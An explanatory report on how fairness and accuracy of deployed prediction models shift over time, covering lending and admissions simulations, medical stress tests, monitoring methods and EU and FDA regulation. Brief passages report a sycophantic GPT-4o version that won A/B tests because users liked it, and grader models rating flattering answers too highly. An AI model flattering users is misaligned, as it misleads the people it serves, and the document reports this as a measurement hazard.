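A borrower's score rises on average only if their probability of repaying is above two-thirds. Lending to people who are less likely than that to repay lowers their scores on average, even if the bank is trying to treat their group fairly.

Suppose a bank earns 1 unit from each repaid loan and loses 4 from each default. On average, it profits only from applicants whose chance of repaying is above 80%. Group A has 100 applicants, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 30% chance. Group B has 900 applicants, of whom 540 have a 90% chance and 360 have a 70% chance. The table shows what happens if the bank maximizes its profit under each rule.

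| Rule | Loans to group A | Loans to group B | Average score change in group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 20 | 540 | +10.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 40 | about 525 | +12 |
| Demographic parity | 60 | 540 | −4.5 |

Under demographic parity, the bank must lend to the same share of each group. Group B is much larger and more profitable, so the bank keeps lending to 60% of it and raises group A's share to match. This means lending to 20 people in group A who each have a 30% chance of repaying, and about 14 of them default. Equal opportunity requires the bank to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay. In this example, that rule adds only borrowers who gain on average.

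Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, and that each rule can help in situations where the other does harm. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. This can happen when that group is so unequal that a few strong applicants make up most of the people who would repay. The bank's ordinary rule may then already lend to a larger share of repayers in that group than in the other.

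In this model, a bank with no fairness rule never lowers a group's average score, because Liu and colleagues assume the bank is more cautious than its borrowers need to be. The assumption is reasonable for lending, since a default can cost the bank the whole loan while repayment earns it only interest. But the model also assumes that a refusal has no effect on the applicant. If refusal lowered applicants' later chances of success, cautious lending would look worse.

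Liu and colleagues also found that fairness rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores. The bank then lends too little to that group, so it can make more extra loans that benefit the borrowers. As an alternative to both rules, they suggest that the bank raise the group's average score as much as possible within a limit on lost profit. The bank would have to know how loans affect scores.

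### Repeating the decision many times

Liu and colleagues analysed a single round of lending, while *Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour, Srinivasan and others at Google, 2020) simulated many. In the lending results described in *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020), a bank that followed equal opportunity sometimes used a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than a bank that only maximised profit. Over 100 steps, this widened the gap in credit scores between the groups. The disadvantaged group also received many more loans, so whether the rule harmed that group depends on whether one values access to credit or high scores more.

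The simulation also showed that a bank can meet equal opportunity at every step and still fail it over all the steps combined. Suppose that in the first year the bank lends to 50% of the people in each group who would repay, and in the second year it lends to 90%.

| | Would repay, year 1 | Would repay, year 2 | Received a loan, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 100 | 300 | 320 of 400 (80%) |
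| Second group | 300 | 100 | 240 of 400 (60%) |

An audit of both years together would show a 20-point gap, even though an audit of each year separately would show none. This is because most people in the second group who would have repaid applied in the year when the bank was strict.

The paper's other two simulations modelled how a limited number of inspectors are divided among sites where harmful incidents occur, and how college applicants are admitted when they can raise their test scores at a cost. D'Amour and his co-authors concluded from all three simulations that analysing a single step gives an incomplete picture of the long-term effects.

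### When fairness rules help

The effect of a fairness rule depends on how people respond to being accepted or refused. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) studies repeated decisions by an institution that cannot directly observe who is qualified. Acceptance can give people resources that help them become or stay qualified, which the paper calls the *leg-up* effect, but it can also reduce their motivation. The share of qualified people in each group changes from round to round until it reaches an equilibrium.

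A simplified example shows why it matters whether acceptance raises or lowers the share of people who are qualified in the next round. In the leg-up case, 30% of refused people in group A and 50% in group B are qualified in the next round, and acceptance raises both rates by 40 percentage points. In the lost-motivation case, the rates for refused people are 60% and 80%, and acceptance lowers both by 40 points. This example keeps acceptance rates fixed, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' model they depend on how many people are qualified.

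| Effect of acceptance | Accepted, A and B | Qualified afterwards, A and B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | 25% and 75% | 40% and 80% | 40 points |
| Leg-up | 50% and 50% | 50% and 70% | 20 points |
| Lost motivation | 25% and 75% | 50% and 50% | 0 points |
| Lost motivation | 50% and 50% | 40% and 60% | 20 points |

Demographic parity halves the gap in the leg-up case and creates a gap in the lost-motivation case. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the same rule can promote equality or worsen disparity. The result depends on how people respond and on whether equally qualified people in different groups have different features, such as credit scores.

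A fairness rule can also benefit the lender. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares policies that weight fairness and the lender's losses differently. On the original data, more fairness always increases the lender's losses. After deployment, a fairer policy can be at least as good for both sides and better for one.

In the lending example, the bank loses an average of 0.1 units on a loan to an applicant with a 78% chance of repaying, so a bank that only maximises profit refuses the loan. But the loan would raise the applicant's score by an average of 25.5 points, which could make later loans profitable. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that when borrowers at the lender's break-even point become less costly to it after a loan than after a refusal, giving fairness a very small weight is a poor choice for both sides. This holds for a form of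 fairness that helps the worse-off group without reducing anyone's chance of a loan. If the rule can also reduce lending to the better-off group, the result holds only if the gain from one group outweighs the loss from the other.

This result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' warning, because lending to people slightly below the bank's break-even point can help them, while lending to people with a 30% chance of repaying harms them.

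Valdrighi and colleagues also caution that lenders who measure their losses by wrong predictions can become more accurate because their applicants are worse off. If an applicant has a 60% chance of repaying, the best yes-or-no prediction is wrong 40% of the time. If debt reduces that chance to 20%, the best prediction is wrong only 20% of the time. Similarly, the hospital's AUC rose after it withdrew radiotherapy.

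Earlier research found that a single institution could reach a long-term target for an under-represented group by balancing applicants' scores against the group's share of places. *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement* (2024) extends this to several institutions competing for the same applicants, and finds that the feedback then needs careful design.

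### Gaps between identical groups

Most of this research starts with groups that already differ. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) starts with two identical groups and a college with too few places for everyone. The college admits the most qualified applicants and treats both groups alike. Attending makes students and the generation that follows them more likely to be highly qualified.

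Suppose each group has 100 people and the college has 60 places. By chance, one generation has 60 highly qualified people in group A and 40 in group B. The college gives 36 places to group A and 24 to group B, so 60% of the highly qualified people in each group get in. The decision meets equalised odds, but group A gets 50% more places than group B, which gives group A's next generation an advantage.

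In the basic model, such gaps fade on average and then reappear by chance. They are larger in small populations and last longer when college matters more to people's prospects. If the leading group also gets even a slight extra advantage, such as better social networks, a gap that began by chance can become permanent. An auditor who checked each round of admissions would find nothing wrong.

### Real data and assumed responses

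| Study | Data | How people respond to decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Schrouff and colleagues | Real patients in the US and Colombia | Not studied |
| Yang and colleagues | Real medical images from several countries | Not studied |
| Liu and colleagues | Real credit scores from 2003 | Assumed |
| Srinivasan, on lending | Simulated applicants | Assumed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Invented data and real datasets | Assumed |
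| Valdrighi and colleagues | Real credit scores | Assumed |
| Pokharel and colleagues | Simulated populations | Assumed |

The medical studies give the strongest evidence that a fairness result can change after deployment, though they tested models on stored records and did not follow patients whose doctors used the models. The lending and admissions studies prove what would happen if people responded in particular ways. Using real credit scores makes the starting point more realistic, but those scores do not show how a loan changes a borrower's later score.

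The conclusion can depend on those assumptions. In the lending example, demographic parity lowered group A's average score by 4.5 points. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 75 points instead of 150, the same loans would raise the average by 12 points, exactly as much as lending with no fairness rule.

Researchers have tried to replace the assumed responses with estimates in two ways. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a method that learns from records of what happened to people after an existing model's decisions, so it needs no formula for the response. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, first estimate the response, then look for a policy that leads to a chosen fair outcome from any starting point. Their guarantee holds only if people keep responding the same way over time, and they tested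 the method in simulations.

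## How evaluation and regulation should respond

Each cause of failure needs its own check, and researchers have tested some of these checks much more thoroughly than others.

| Cause | Main response | Evidence for the response |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Train several copies and choose by stress tests | Many retraining experiments, few comparisons with real shifts |
| Structural conflict | Remove the spurious feature or collect data that break its link with the label | Audits and benchmarks |
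| External shift | Local validation, silent trials and monitoring | Many hospital studies; simulated faults for monitoring without labels |
| Feedback | A randomised group without predictions | A few trials, mostly outside medicine |
| Fairness that changes over time | Repeated audits and simulation before launch | Stored records and assumed responses |

Most of these responses concern testing, because training methods designed for robustness rarely beat ordinary training on unfamiliar sources.

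### Several seeds and written requirements

A developer who trains one model and reports one score doesn't show buyers how much the result depended on the random seed. Buyers can see this if the developer trains copies with several seeds and reports the average and worst results on the held-out test and each stress test. Training more copies makes rare problems more likely to appear. If one training run in five goes badly, ten copies have an 89% chance of including a bad run. If one in twenty does, a developer needs 59 copies for a 95% chance of seeing one. Training that many copies is affordable for a small medical model, but pretraining a large language model that many times is not.

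The spread between copies describes the pipeline, but a hospital installs only one copy. That copy needs its own stress-test results.

A useful stress test specifies a change to the input, the correct response and a tolerance. For the kidney-injury model, a test might require that shifting a patient's records by twelve hours changes no more than one warning in a hundred. A requirement that the model "rely on physiology" is too vague to test.

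When several copies of a model have equal held-out scores, the developer can choose the one that does best on the stress tests. That copy's stress-test score will overstate its true accuracy, though, because the score is partly due to luck. Suppose 50 copies all have a true accuracy of 80% on a stress test with 400 images. If their errors are independent, the best copy will score about 84.5%. The developer therefore needs new images to measure the chosen copy's accuracy.

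Averaging the copies avoids the choice and can reduce errors. If three models are each wrong on 20% of cases and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on only 10.4%. But averaging cannot remove an error that most of the copies share. In the hospital example, if 30 of 50 copies follow the scanner tag and 20 follow the lesion, the majority vote follows the tag and is right half the time at the second hospital. Staff can still review the cases where the copies disagree, but they get no warning if all 50 copies follow the tag.

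In a structural conflict, every accurate copy uses the spurious feature, so training more copies with different seeds will not help. The developer has to remove the feature or collect data in which it no longer predicts the label, and accept a lower held-out score. Deciding in advance how large a drop in that score is acceptable makes it harder to reject the better model later.

### Generated images as stress tests

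Simple edits to an image, such as higher contrast, may not resemble any change that occurs in a clinic. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) instead trained a generative model to redraw a patient's image as if a different scanner had taken it.

The generator represents an image using hidden variables and recorded attributes such as the type of scanner. The researchers change the scanner type, keep the hidden variables fixed and have the generator redraw the image. This should change the scanner's effects while leaving the patient's anatomy largely the same. The generator learns from images and their recorded attributes, so training it doesn't require diagnoses.

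The team trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one type of scanner, or from patients of one recorded sex, and tested them on the other group. They compared the real change in performance with the changes on redrawn images and after five simple edits, including blurring and brightening. In another experiment, networks trained on mammograms from one scanner estimated breast density on images from three others.

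| Shift | Correlation with real change, redrawn images | Correlation, best simple edit | Direction correct, redrawn images |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex together | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

The redrawn images were less reliable for predicting the size of the change in AUC. For one mammography scanner, their average error was 0.031, hardly better than the 0.033 for the best simple edit. For another, they did slightly worse than simple edits.

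The high correlations also do not mean that the test can choose between tied models. In the X-ray scanner experiment, performance fell when models moved to one scanner and rose when they moved to the other. A test can produce a high correlation by detecting only that difference. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With nine models for each direction, a test that separated the two directions perfectly but ranked the models within each at random would have a tau of about 0.53. The observed tau was 0.49. In the experiment on recorded sex, tau was 0.70, which suggests that the test carried some information about individual models there.

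The generator had also been trained on images from the scanners it imitated, though not from the patients in the test. A hospital could use the method when it has plenty of images from a new scanner but few diagnoses. The method would not work for a scanner that nobody has used yet. Stammel and colleagues caution that it does not predict performance under arbitrary unseen conditions.

### Claims tied to a place and a population

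External shift is harder to overlook when evaluators state where a performance claim applies. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose an "evaluation contract" for this purpose in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. The evaluator first identifies the decision the evidence must support, then specifies the ability being evaluated, the population and conditions, the number of opportunities for failure, how staff record failures, and who controls the data.

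Their main example is automated driving. Suppose one company reports 10 crashes in one million miles and another reports 20 in ten million. The first has fewer crashes but five times the crash rate. Even those rates are not comparable if one company drives only on quiet roads in good weather. The same reasoning applies to the sepsis models, whose AUC depended on the definition of sepsis, the patients included and whether the score came before treatment.

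Lin and colleagues also point out that a company may be unable to recover information it did not record from the start, so they recommend planning what to record before deployment. They recommend independent replication and audits because the operator usually has both the best data and an interest in the result.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) adds consequences for claims that fail. Under its "Validity Case", an institution states the claim behind a decision, the evidence for it and the limits of its use. For example, good evidence that a model predicts how long people stay in a job would not justify an employer in calling an applicant lazy. If the evidence proves inadequate, the institution must narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions it affected. Neither proposal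 has been tried in practice, so it is unknown whether such documents would change what buyers do.

### Silent trials

A hospital can check a claim about a model by testing the model on its own old records and then running a *silent trial*, in which the model scores current patients but staff do not see the scores. Old records may be tidier than the live data feed, so a silent trial can reveal missing inputs and delays that the first test would miss. It also shows how many alerts staff would receive at each threshold. Because no one acts on the scores, they cannot influence the diagnoses used to judge them. The tests of Epic's second sepsis model at Mass General Brigham and Tufts Medicine had this advantage.

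The number of sick patients limits how precisely a trial can measure a model's sensitivity. A hospital needs 256 patients with the disease to measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, with roughly 95% confidence. In the first Michigan study, sepsis occurred in 6.6% of hospitalisations. At that rate, the hospital would have to follow about 3,900 hospitalisations.

A silent trial cannot show whether alerts help, since nobody receives them. Its results also cover only the period in which it ran, so the hospital has to keep checking the model after launch.

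### Monitoring before the labels arrive

Labels often arrive too late to give a useful warning. A lender, for example, may wait months to learn that a borrower has defaulted, so many engineers watch for changes in the inputs instead. However, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that these changes correlate only weakly with drops in performance.

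A common alternative estimates current performance from older, labelled records. *Importance weighting* gives each old record this weight:

weight = how common such inputs are now / how common they were then

The method then calculates the model's performance on the weighted records. It assumes covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the same input still has the same chance of each label. A fault in the data can break that assumption.

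For example, suppose a music service uses a model to predict which subscribers will leave. In the old records, 80% of users are active and 20% are inactive. The model predicts that active users will stay, which is right 90% of the time, and that inactive users will leave, which is right 60% of the time. Its accuracy is 84%. This month, half the users are inactive, so importance weighting gives an estimated accuracy of 75%.

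If users really have become less active, and each kind of user leaves at the same rate as before, 75% is correct. Suppose instead that a database error has recorded zero activity for 30% of users who are in fact active. The model predicts that all of them will leave, but only 10% do. Its true accuracy is then 60%. The inputs are identical in the two cases, so nobody can tell from them whether the accuracy is 75% or 60%.

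Leest and colleagues studied this problem by comparing importance weighting with *optimal transport* on real subscription data. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones on the assumption that the recorded inputs have changed but the labels have not. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1.

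| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity data missing after a database error | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only for the kind of change it assumed. When both kinds occurred, assuming no change was more accurate than either method.

Their own method uses the software's logs of what went wrong, such as whether each attempt to combine two tables succeeded. The engineers reproduce the same fault in the old, labelled records. They then weight those records to match the current population, using only data the fault did not affect, and measure the model's performance. They repeat the test without the fault to find out how much a repair would help.

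When subscription data had missing values, this method reduced the average error in estimated accuracy to 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. It was usually the best method across the other datasets too. One exception was loan data with missing values, where assuming no change gave the best estimate of the F1 score.

The faults were simulated, and in the main tests the method was given the exact faults that had occurred. It still missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8 of a twelve-week example, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled from the previous week for reasons the study did not establish. A method that uses only inputs cannot reliably detect a change in how those inputs relate to outcomes.

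Detecting such a change requires some current labels, though a small sample may be enough. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) presents a method for teams that use one language model to grade another's answers because expert judgement is expensive. The method estimates how the grading model's grades relate to trusted grades, then checks that relation on a small sample from each new version of the system. If the check fails, the team must collect more trusted grades or stop reporting a score for that version.

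A test of the method compared five versions of a system on 4,961 prompts. Using trusted grades for 5% of the answers to correct the cheap grades, the method ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time, at about one-fourteenth of the cost of giving every answer a trusted grade. It also flagged a deliberately unhelpful version whose cheap grades were misleadingly high. Without the correction, 95% confidence intervals based on the cheap grades missed the true value in all 50 repetitions. The trusted grades came from OpenAI's GPT-5, not from users or experts, so if both graders rated flattering answers too highly, the check would not detect it.

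### A group without predictions

Monitoring can show that performance has changed, but it cannot separate the model's effect from outside events. To do that, an organisation needs to withhold predictions for a randomly chosen group. It should also record every score, who saw it, what they did next and what happened to the person scored. Without a record of actions, a disappointing result is hard to interpret, as it was in Wisconsin, where no one knew what schools had done for pupils at high risk.

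Withholding predictions from a smaller share of patients leaves fewer people without them but requires a larger trial. Suppose follow-up care prompted by a model would reduce the share of patients who return to hospital from 20% to 18%. With an even split, the hospital needs about 12,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and 6,000 of them go without predictions. If it withholds predictions from 10% of patients, it needs about 33,500, but only 3,350 go without. These figures assume that the hospital randomises individual patients. Randomising whole wards usually requires more patients.

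Staff may object that withholding a helpful prediction is unethical. That objection is strong once there is good evidence that a model helps, but few models have such evidence when a hospital installs them. A hospital that plans to introduce a model gradually can randomize the order in which wards receive it. Every ward eventually gets the model, and the wards still waiting serve as a comparison group.

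The comparison should use outcomes that matter to the people affected, such as survival. In the radiotherapy example, the AUC rose while fewer patients survived. Even a randomised test can mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o did better in OpenAI's A/B tests because users liked it.

Researchers have long used randomised trials, so there is little doubt that they can measure a model's effect. But few organisations have run such trials on deployed prediction models, so there is much less evidence about how these models affect people.

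### Repeated fairness audits

An organisation should repeat a fairness audit when its population, its model or the use of its predictions changes, and also at regular intervals, because some changes go unnoticed. Audit results for small groups are imprecise. If a group has 40 people with a disease and the model's true sensitivity is 80%, the measured value can be 13 points too high or too low, so a new gap of 10 points might be due to chance. Combining data from several periods reduces this uncertainty and can reveal gaps that no single period shows, as in the lending example, where the model passed in each year but failed when the two years were combined.

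Before launch, an organisation can simulate how its decisions might change the population. The simulation is often useful for finding the value of an assumption at which the conclusion changes. In the lending example, demographic parity raises group A's average credit score if a default lowers a borrower's score by less than about 130 points, and reduces the average if the drop is larger. So the bank must measure the effect of a default before adopting the rule. No study described here has compared such a simulation with the results of a real launch, so a small pilot is safer than relying on the simulation alone.

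Auditors also need to know which group each person belongs to, and privacy law often restricts that information. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends an existing exception for high-risk systems. It lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases, when strictly necessary and with safeguards.

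### The European rules

The same regulation amends the EU's AI Act, the main European law on artificial intelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. They postpone the requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that score loan applicants, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products such as medical devices must comply from 2 August 2028.

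The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must declare in the instructions the level of accuracy and the measure they used. Article 15 does not specify whose data the figure must come from, so a held-out score from the developer's own hospitals might appear to satisfy it. Mukundan and colleagues note that Articles 9 and 10 cover testing, bias and whether the data suit the setting.

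Article 15 also addresses feedback by requiring developers of systems that continue to learn after sale to reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". This describes a policing model that retrains on the records of its own patrols. It does not clearly cover harm from a model that stays fixed after deployment, such as the one that led doctors to withhold radiotherapy. A more general duty to withstand errors arising from interaction with people might cover that model, but the wording is vague. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions.

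Systems already on the market before the new dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. The general rule handles distribution shift poorly, because a model can become much less accurate without any change to its design.

Developers must also monitor high-risk systems after sale. The amendments replaced a planned compulsory monitoring template with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027. Developers can therefore adapt monitoring to their products, but buyers may find it harder to compare the results.

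### The American rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. A strict review of every update would discourage developers from repairing a model whose performance had declined. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a developer can instead submit a plan that describes its intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

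The value of an update plan depends on its tests. If a retrained model only has to pass a held-out test, it could start relying on a different feature while keeping the same score. A plan that included stress tests and training with several random seeds would protect better against this. If the new training data include patients whose care changed because of earlier alerts, the plan should explain how the developer will account for this.

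The FDA's work on monitoring is less advanced. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes draft guidance under which developers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after sale. In September 2025 the agency asked for practical ways to measure how devices perform in use and to detect changes over time, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). In August 2026 it also asked about monitoring in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

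*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 authorised AI devices are already available, that regulators have no central system for tracking their performance, and that the FDA has now awarded a contract to develop one.

### Cost, small hospitals and tests that become targets

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warned that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. This concern is reasonable if checks cost the same for every product, since a scheduling tool doesn't need the same evidence as a model that decides who receives intensive care. The Chamber itself supports basing requirements on how independently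 a device acts and how much harm an error could do. Change control plans can also reduce costs by letting developers repair a model without applying again.

Small hospitals have too few sepsis cases, a harder problem that money alone can't solve. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year would need almost four years to see the 256 cases in the earlier calculation. In one year it would see about 66, enough to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about 10 points. That is too imprecise to choose between two good models, but it would easily distinguish 80% from the 33% that researchers found in Michigan. Similar hospitals can also combine their results, provided they check for large differences between sites.

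The American Hospital Association wants monitoring after deployment to depend on risk, according to the trade magazine 24x7. It also asked the FDA to adapt its system for reporting harmful events so that it captures differences between training data and real patients. Such reports could help hospitals that have too few patients to detect a problem themselves. However, staff can report only the failures they notice, and they may attribute a missed diagnosis to bad luck rather than to the model.

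Monitoring can also produce more warnings than staff can investigate. If a team runs 40 checks a week and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will average two false alarms a week. Stricter thresholds produce fewer false alarms but delay the detection of real faults. Ranking warnings by their estimated effect on performance is more useful. In one week of Leest and colleagues' example, a database error removed profile data for many subscribers, but repairing it would have improved performance only slightly. A less conspicuous error in the payment data had a larger effect on performance.

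Stress tests can lose their value once developers train models to pass them. Stammel and colleagues note that simple edits such as changes in brightness resemble the altered images that developers already use in training, so a test based on them can overestimate robustness. Evaluators can keep some tests secret, replace them regularly and compare the results with how the model performs after deployment. If they publish the requirement but hide the test images, developers will still know what the model has to do. If the model then meets the requirement on images the developers have never seen, training for the test has done some good.
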